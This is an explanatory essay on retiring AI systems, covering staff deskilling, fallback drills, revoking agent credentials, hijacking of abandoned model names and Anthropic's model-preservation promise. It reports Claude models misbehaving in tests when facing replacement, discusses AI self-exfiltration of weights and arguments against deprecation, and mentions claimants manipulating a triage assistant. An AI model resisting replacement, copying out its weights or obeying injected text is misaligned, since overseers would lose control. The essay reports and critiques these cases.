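Most experiments on office work measure whether people learn a new skill, not whether they forget an old one. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, warns against confusing the use of existing skills with the formation of new ones, and finds that current evidence can't show whether AI is eroding skills across a population.

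Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to complete a task with a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. Anthropic, where the researchers worked, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. Like the accountant who had only ever used FixSyst, the engineers with the assistant could finish the work with help but had learned less about how to check it.

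Whether people keep their skills depends on how they use the assistant. Fan cites an experiment with 211 people in which access to AI raised their later scores on work done without it. The gains were mostly among those who had asked it to explain concepts, and those who had it write text lost their gains once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. Users who showed signs of relying on AI in practice improved more slowly, except those linked to teams for elite contests. In both studies people chose how to use AI, so differences in ability or motivation may explain part of the results.

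Losing an assistant can also reduce people's willingness to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment in which 168 people answered questions with or without AI, then all worked alone. Those who had used AI skipped more of the final problems and solved 76% of them on average, compared with 89% for the others. A similar reaction at the insurer would show up as staff passing claims to a supervisor because they don't want to decide.

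The insurer also can't use good results with the assistant to judge how well people would work without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people's performance with AI systematically overestimated how well they did later without it.

One real withdrawal, Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023, had a more encouraging result. *AI and jobs* (2025) summarises a study of 36,000 GitHub users by Kreitmeir and Raschky. The study found that less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones were slightly slower at routine tasks. ChatGPT had been available for only a few months by then, so few people could have forgotten how to work without it.

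### What the organisation forgets

AccComp's missing allocations were partly due to a lack of skill, but the company had also lost track of what its software did. *Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations* (2019) re-examines this case and two others, and treats deskilling as a separate problem from managing knowledge shared between people and software.

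Much of what an organisation knows about an AI system is in the heads of the people who set it up. The insurer should write it down while they still work there.

| What disappears | What to record | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Where each input comes from and who maintains it | The postcode comes from the customer database, not the claim form |
| Labelling rules | How staff decide unclear cases | A leak from a neighbour's flat goes to the liability team |
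| Prompts | Every version, with the reason for each change | A line about old policy numbers dates from a merger |
| Thresholds | The value, its date and the test behind it | The 80% limit suited the old model's confidence scores |
| Known failures | The input, the wrong answer, the fix and a test for it | Claimants who wrote "treat as urgent" jumped the queue |
| Reasons for past choices | What the team rejected and why | A cheaper model missed urgent injuries |

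The reasons for a system's settings are the easiest part of the record to leave out because the system runs without them. But someone who finds an 80% limit with no explanation can't tell whether it protects customers or is left over from an old test. With a hosted model, the insurer can't find out some facts, such as what the provider trained it on, and the record should list these as unknown.

The record also has to be easy to find. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) identified several datasets that kept circulating after they were withdrawn. It proposed that a withdrawal should address the risks, the effects on users, the timetable, a way to appeal and what happens afterwards, and called for a central archive to track withdrawals. Suppose the insurer stops using a set of past conversations because some agents misled customers. If the explanation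 is in an email and the data is in a shared folder, the next team may train a model on the data, so the explanation should be in the same folder.

Interviews with the people who run the system and correct its mistakes can uncover things nobody has written down. Useful questions include what they stopped doing when the assistant was introduced, what they fix without reporting, and which unusual claims they check first. But AccComp's accountants could not name functions they had never noticed, so the insurer should also have staff process some claims by hand from start to finish and compare every field with the assistant's version. If the assistant has been marking duplicate claims and nobody on staff does so, the comparison will show it, while interviews alone might not.

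Someone who did not build the assistant could check the record by using it to set up a copy. Every question that person has to ask the builders points to a gap in the record.

Written instructions can't replace practice. Bainbridge noted that procedures never cover every situation, so operators still have to fill the gaps themselves.

### Regular practice

An organisation doesn't have to preserve every old skill. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. The technology improved until they could handle many complications without opening it. Similarly, the insurer could let manual sorting skills lapse if it had another dependable fallback.

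The insurer's staff can practise regularly on the random 1% of claims, or 400 a day, that people sort to provide correct labels. Splitting these among all 100 staff would give each person only four claims a day, too few for useful practice. If three or four people a day sorted 120 claims each instead, everyone would get one session a month. Each session would last three hours at the fallback plan's assumed speed of 300 claims in a 7.5-hour day.

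Nobody knows whether three hours a month is enough. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) says researchers still have to measure the effect of requiring a reserve of human capacity. It proposes introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and testing their unaided performance along the way. The insurer could borrow this method by starting the monthly sessions in half its teams, chosen at random, and comparing the two halves six months later.

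### Testing the 30,000 claims

The plan's figure of 30,000 claims assumes that 100 people can sort 300 each. To test it, the insurer picks 20 of those people at random, since volunteers would probably be the most confident, and has them sort claims for a full shift. They work on copies while the assistant routes the real claims, so their mistakes harm nobody. The insurer hides the assistant's suggestions and summaries from them. It starts the test without warning and records how long the first person takes to begin sorting.

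Suppose the 20 people sort 4,600 claims, an average of 230 each. Reviewers check a random 1,000 of those claims and find 25 sent to the wrong team. The insurer also finds that only 90 of the 100 people on its list are at work on a typical day.

| Measure | Plan | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Staff available | 100 | 90 |
| Claims per person per day | 300 | 230 |
| Claims sorted per day | 30,000 | 20,700 |
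| Share misrouted | 1% | 2.5% |
| Claims misrouted per day | 300 | About 520 |
| Claims added to the queue per day | 10,000 | 19,300 |

After a five-day outage, 96,500 claims would be waiting instead of 50,000. Chance could not easily explain why the average fell so far below 300. If individual totals typically varied by about 50 claims, the true average would probably lie between 207 and 253.

The average also combines two different groups. Suppose 12 of the 20 people sorted claims before the insurer introduced the assistant and now average 260 a day, while the eight who joined later average 185. The longer-serving staff may need only practice, but the newer ones need someone to teach them the job. If the insurer provides neither, 90 people would sort only 16,650 claims a day once all the longer-serving staff have left.

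Keeping the same 20 people sorting for two more days would show how quickly they regain speed. If each sorted 280 claims on the third day, the full staff could sort 25,200, and the insurer would know that it needs the most extra help in the first two days.

As in its tests of new models, the insurer should add past urgent injury claims (100 in this case) and count the misses separately. It should also count the claims that clerks refer to a supervisor, because a clerk who refers every difficult claim will look fast and accurate.

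The insurer can use these results to set a minimum staffing level. If each person sorts 230 claims a day, sorting 30,000 takes 131 people at work, or 146 on the list if one in ten is away. At the old speed of 300 each, it takes 100 at work and 112 on the list. Restoring that speed would mean training 34 fewer people, but the insurer would still need 12 more than it has now. Another 10,000 claims a day would go unsorted unless the second provider or simple rules could handle them.

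## Switching off, and what to do with what remains

On day 60 the provider retires the insurer's old model, and requests for it start to fail. The API key that sent those requests still works, because it is tied to the insurer's account rather than to one model. Anyone who finds the key can use the provider's newer models at the insurer's expense. The assistant's login to the claims database also works until someone closes it. The insurer should shut off this access before it deals with records and weights, since an intruder could copy or alter both.

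### Stopping an agent that has work in progress

An agent is harder to switch off than a model that only answers requests. Suppose the insurer also has an agent that books emergency plumbers for water-damage claims. The agent has its own accounts and hands some tasks to smaller agents that have their own access keys. An engineer stops the main agent at 5 p.m., when 30 bookings are waiting for the plumbing company's software to confirm them overnight.

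*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs of a successful shutdown can mislead. The table applies this analysis to the insurer.

| What the engineer sees | What it shows | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program has stopped | Nothing is running on the insurer's server | The plumbing company confirms the 30 bookings |
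| The plumbing company acknowledges a request to cancel | It received the request | It had already confirmed some of the bookings |
| The agent's key no longer works | Nobody can use that key for new requests | A smaller agent makes a booking with its own key |
| Both companies' queues are empty | Each was empty when someone looked | A booking in transit arrives a moment later |

Zhu and Wang propose withdrawing the agent's authority at the source and also putting a barrier at each service that carries out its requests. They tested this on simulated services, using an action scheduled before the shutdown. The action went ahead in two runs where they only sent a cancellation and in one where they only withdrew the authority. The services refused it in two runs with the barrier, and in two more that involved a restart or an outdated process. These results show that withdrawing authority at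 the source is not enough by itself, but seven runs on the researchers' own test system can't show how often real agents act after a shutdown.

The insurer should therefore ask the plumbing company to refuse new requests from the agent's account and to list every booking it has already accepted. If staff assumed the 30 bookings were gone and made them again, 30 households could each get two plumbers. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) warns of the same mistake when a program repeats a purchase after a timeout. It also points out that revoking access cannot recall information already delivered, so the plumbing company will still have the customers' addresses.

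Revoking too much causes a different problem. If the motor team uses one of the smaller agents to send tow trucks, deleting that agent would leave drivers stranded. Zhu and Wang's method removes only the authority that came from the retired agent and keeps anything with independent approval. If a service doesn't reply, it records the result as indeterminate instead of assuming success. The insurer could do the same and give each unanswered request to a named person to pursue.

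### Credentials that outlive their agent

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes ending an agent's current session from permanently removing its identity and permissions. If only the session ends, other systems may still trust the agent's registration, which an attacker could use later. The paper recommends deleting the agent's identity from the company's central directory and from every access list, and transferring or closing whatever the agent owns.

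*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a "retired" state, separate from deletion, so that audit records survive. The two recommendations are compatible if the insurer deletes the agent's permissions but keeps a record of its name, owner, abilities and dates. Without that record, an investigator who found "agent 14" in a payment log two years later couldn't find out what it had been.

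There is little direct evidence on how often credentials still work after the agents that used them are switched off. Researchers have mostly studied a related problem, credentials that owners expose by accident. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, add-ons that give agents new abilities, from a marketplace of about 170,000. An attacker could have used 89.6% of the leaked credentials immediately. Deleting a credential from the original skill often did not help, because other developers had already copied the skill with the credential in it.

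Keys can also keep working long after they are exposed. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) found 1,748 working keys to 14 popular services on the public web, though it did not focus on AI. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites earlier research by Meli and colleagues, who found that many secrets in public GitHub projects still worked long after they were published. If owners often fail to revoke keys that anyone can see, they probably also miss keys in the settings of an agent that nobody uses any more.

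Chen and Zhang traced 73.5% of the vulnerabilities to debugging messages, which agent software passes to the model as text. The insurer's logs may therefore contain working keys. The insurer should revoke any keys they contain before archiving them, or everyone who can read the archive will also have the agent's access.

The main official advice comes from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre. Their guidance, which the US agency CISA (2026) released on 1 May, recommends that staff keep a register of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not on the register. The agencies also want credentials to expire when a job is complete, so that access ends even if everyone forgets about the agent. The guidance covers designing, developing, deploying and operating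 agents, but has no section on withdrawing them.

The insurer still has to confirm that traffic has stopped. It should look at refused requests, because a report of successful ones won't show attempts to use a revoked key. It should keep recording refusals for a year to catch infrequent jobs. Each refusal points to a forgotten program or an intruder. The provider's bill and the claims database's login history can reveal access by another route.

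### Abandoned model names

A withdrawn model's name can be dangerous if someone else can reuse it. Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, identifies each model by its owner's name followed by the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an owner deleted its account, a stranger could register the same name and publish a harmful model at the old address. Programs that requested the model by name alone would then download the stranger's version.

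Users may get some warning if the owner deletes the account, because downloads fail until someone else takes the name. They get none if the owner first transfers the model to a new account, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name and downloads keep working until a stranger registers it and the redirect stops. A company that buys a competitor, moves its models and closes its old account could cause this without realising.

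Saraf and Balassiano work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security services, but they demonstrated the problem directly by registering abandoned names and uploading test models. This gave them access to the environments in which Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry ran the models. They later removed the harmful code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names a stranger could claim. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose owners no longer exist and blocking their deployment on Vertex AI. The underlying problem remained when they published their findings that September.

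They recommend requesting an exact version of a model by its commit ID, a code computed from the files' contents and history. An impostor's files would have a different ID, so the download would fail instead of loading the wrong model. A user who has checked a model can also keep a private copy, which will keep working whatever happens to the public one. Developers should also search their code for old names, including in comments and default settings, because someone may copy an old name into a working program.

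### What to keep and what to delete

The insurer needs its records to investigate old decisions, but they contain names, addresses and details of injuries. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. Other rules set minimum periods. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months unless other law provides differently, though sorting property claims is probably not a high-risk use.

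Six months can be far too short a time to keep logs. Disputes over Michigan's MiDAS accusations, for example, lasted for years. Suppose customers have six years to sue over an unfair refusal, but the insurer deletes its routing logs after six months. If a customer sued after that, nobody could check whether the assistant had sent the claim to the wrong team.

| Record | Reason to keep it | Risk of keeping it | What the insurer could do |
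|---|---|---|---|
| Claims and routing decisions | Customers may challenge them | Reveals injuries and finances | Replace names with codes; delete when the time limit for lawsuits passes |
| Prompts, settings and test results | Explain how the assistant worked | Little, once personal details are gone | Keep longest |
| Customer conversations | Show what the assistant promised | Contain private details nobody needed | Keep those linked to a claim or complaint; delete the rest sooner |
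| Agent's notes about customers | May explain an action | Staff could mistake guesses for facts | Move out of live files |
| Copies held by vendors | May fill gaps in the insurer's archive | Insurer does not control them | Export what it needs, then ask for deletion and written confirmation |

The two duties conflict most sharply when a customer asks the insurer to delete everything it holds about them. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data an organisation must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The insurer could therefore keep the record of a disputed claim but delete the customer's unrelated conversations.

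A court can also suspend normal deletion. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The order applied until September, and those users had no part in the lawsuit. An owner that collects less data has less to preserve under such an order.

Every set of records should have a deletion date and a named owner before the project team breaks up. Otherwise the archive may survive for years because nobody feels entitled to delete it. The six agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it, and preventing AI agents from writing to logs at all. Both measures matter during a shutdown, when a clean-up program with broad permissions could destroy the evidence of the retired system's mistakes.

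### Who answers for past decisions

Switching off a system does not transfer responsibility for what it did. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. The insurer would similarly be responsible for its assistant's decisions. It might recover some of the cost from the provider, but standard contracts usually limit what the provider has to pay.

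Agents raise the harder question of exactly when their authority ends. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that a legal document revoking an agent's authority should also settle the status of the agent's earlier actions and of anything it attempts afterwards. The revocation would also cover every smaller agent that got its authority from the first. If ending the agent's authority completely would cause serious loss, the owner could narrow it instead.

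This is a proposal and not current law, but the insurer could write a simple version, which might state that it will honour bookings made before 5 p.m. and that the agent has no authority to make others. The insurer would also have to send this to the plumbing company, because a plumber who accepts a booking at 6 p.m. without knowing about the change has a good argument for being paid.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

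The provider decides what happens to the weights of the insurer's old hosted model, and most providers say little about their plans. Anthropic was unusually specific in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its development and use when deprecating it, and to keep the transcripts with a report on the model's deployment. It said it would record any preferences the model has about future models, but did not promise to act on them.

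Anthropic gave four reasons for reducing the harm that retiring a model can do. One is that some Claude models acted badly in tests when they faced replacement. The table lists each reason alongside what stored weights can achieve.

| Concern | What keeping the weights offers | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour by models facing replacement | Retirement is reversible, which may make such behaviour less likely | Nobody has shown how much difference the promise makes |
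| Users who value a particular model | The company could bring it back | They can't use a model in storage |
| Research on older models | The company can rerun experiments | Outside researchers still need access |
| Possible harm to the models themselves | Avoids a permanent loss, if there is one | It is unknown whether models have interests that storage would serve |

Storing a model costs little compared with running it. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, but if each of the 38 on its lists at the start of December 2026 took up two terabytes, one copy of all of them would fit on four 20-terabyte drives. To use the weights again, engineers would also need software and hardware that could run them, so the company has to preserve more than the weights.

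The promise also lasts only as long as Anthropic does. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but suggested arranging for another organisation to take over the weights if the company closes. This would matter most in a bankruptcy, when creditors might want to sell the weights.

### What happened to Claude Opus 3

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users were fond of it and researchers found it interesting. The company has not promised to keep other models available in the same way.

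Opus 3's retirement interview included a request for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections". Anthropic gave it a newsletter, Claude's Corner, and planned to publish an essay a week for at least three months. Staff would review the essays but not edit them, and would veto one only for a strong reason.

The Decoder reports criticism that philosophical caution in such gestures is becoming hard to distinguish from marketing. The newsletter is open to that criticism, since it attracts attention and costs Anthropic little. Continued access is easier to defend because users and researchers benefit from it even if Opus 3 has no interests.

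In an earlier pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its own retirement but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page. Both steps were sensible whether or not the requests expressed real preferences.

### The welfare argument

If there is a small chance that today's models have interests, a cheap measure that might protect those interests can be worth taking, even for someone who doesn't believe the models are conscious. This argument supports storing weights more strongly than keeping every old model in service, which costs much more.

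Simon Willison, a programmer and writer, rejected the argument when Anthropic announced its policy. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he called model welfare "bizarre science fiction" and described current models as collections of numbers that companies constantly copy and discard. He still supported archiving all weights for other reasons. The disagreement therefore has little effect on whether to keep the files, but it affects how much money and attention a company should give to a model's stated wishes.

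Those stated wishes are weak evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that the context of an interview and a model's trust in the company can bias the answers. Some people who had talked at length with Sonnet 3.6 said its neutral answers did not match what they had seen. Mowshowitz replied that their conversations were also a particular context, and that neither version was obviously the real one. He favoured collecting many conversations from different interviewers. This would show how much the answers vary, though even consistent answers would not prove that a model has experiences.

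*Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) takes the strongest position against retirement. This unfinished essay, written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, argues that deprecation is disrespectful because many older Claude models are strongly averse to it. The group's data suggest that newer models are much less averse. Starlight suspects this is a sign of damage, because the models may have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

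That may be true, but it makes the argument hard to test. If aversion and a lack of aversion are both evidence of harm, no interview could count against the theory. Newer models might also respond more calmly because Anthropic has tried to train them to relate to retirement more positively. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a sign of damage that doesn't depend on what a model says about retirement.

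### When keeping the weights is dangerous

Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, takes the welfare concern seriously but argues that Anthropic should not have made a promise without exceptions. Companies sometimes discover a model's abilities only months after releasing it. If a model turned out to be able to help build biological weapons, deleting its weights might be the only responsible choice, in Haggstrom's view, because criminals could steal the stored weights or an AI system could copy them out.

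Even a small annual risk of theft adds up if a company keeps a model's weights for decades. With a 1% chance of theft each year, the chance of at least one theft in 20 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If offline storage reduced the annual chance to 0.1%, the 20-year figure would be about 2%. These rates are invented, but they show why the quality of storage matters. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping a dangerous model offline in a high-security facility, where researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date.

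The harm a theft would do depends on the model. A thief who stole Opus 3 would gain little, because much more capable models are now available to anyone. But a thief could still gain a lot from an old model that gives unusually good help with a weapon. A company could keep its promise to preserve ordinary models and announce in advance what kind of danger would lead it to delete one.

Haggstrom also objects to preserving weights as a way to prevent bad behaviour by models. He argues that if a company has to adopt a policy to avoid provoking its AI, it should not have deployed that AI. This is a strong objection to relying on a promise to preserve weights as a safety measure, but a weaker one to keeping the promise as one precaution among several, since companies have already deployed models whose behaviour they can't fully predict.

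### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can force an owner to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reached a settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company it accused of misleading customers about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had built with customers' photos, as well as some of the photos. In 2022 the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms developed with data it had collected from children without their parents' consent.

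These orders remove the benefit of breaking the law, which deleting the data alone would not do. European regulators may have a similar power. The European Data Protection Board said in a December 2024 opinion that national authorities could, where proportionate, order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data.

Disputes about training data do not always lead to deletion of the model. Anthropic's 2025 settlement of a lawsuit over pirated books required it to pay $1.5 billion and destroy the pirated files, but not to destroy its models. If a court had ordered Anthropic to delete a model, its preservation promise would not have been a defence.

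The insurer could face this problem on a small scale. Suppose it learns that 500 of the 20,000 conversations in its training data came from customers who had not been properly informed. It can delete those conversations from its files but can't remove their influence from the model's weights. The practical remedy is to delete the fine-tuned model and train another from the same open-weight base, leaving those conversations out. It would also have to find backups and any other model it had trained on the first one's answers. Before deleting anything, it should ask the regulator whether it may run the model on disputed cases and keep the results, because customers might need them as evidence.

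If nobody has ordered deletion and the model isn't dangerous, the insurer has good reason to keep one encrypted copy offline until customers can no longer challenge its decisions. After that, the copy is of little use to anyone and may still contain fragments of private conversations.

### Other companies' policies

In November 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that he had seen nothing comparable to Anthropic's commitments at other AI companies. The retirement policies of OpenAI and Google cover customers' access to a model, not whether the company keeps the weights. Both companies may well archive their weights, but outsiders can't count on it without a public promise.

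Some companies instead publish old weights, as xAI did in August 2025 with Grok 2.5, which it had already replaced. Some people asked Anthropic to do the same with its retired models. Mowshowitz thought this unreasonable because the weights contain trade secrets. He also suggested that releasing them might be bad for the models, if they have interests, since anyone could then alter or mistreat them. Anthropic seems to have been more cautious than its competitors about open weights in general. According to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026), in July 2026 it was the only major AI lab that had not signed an open letter on the subject.

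### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 because every request went through a service that the company or its partners controlled. A developer can't do this with an open-weight model, because each copy runs on its owner's hardware without contacting the developer. If 100,000 people had downloaded a model and 99% of them agreed to delete it, 1,000 people would still have it, and any of them could publish it again.

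In April 2024 a Microsoft research team released a model called WizardLM-2 and soon withdrew it, saying the team had missed a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them elsewhere. Many copies of a popular model have new names or small changes, so even a search for identical files won't find them all.

The developer can still reduce how many people use a dangerous version. It can stop distributing the weights and ask the large hosting services to remove them, which matters because many users don't have the hardware to run a big model themselves. It can publish a corrected version, with a description of the fault and a test that shows whether a copy has it. If the licence allows, it can take action against companies that keep selling access to the old version. These steps won't stop someone who wants the model because of its fault.

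When the developer removes the model from the sharing site, it should keep its account there. An open account can display a warning and direct visitors to the replacement, and it prevents a stranger from registering the name.
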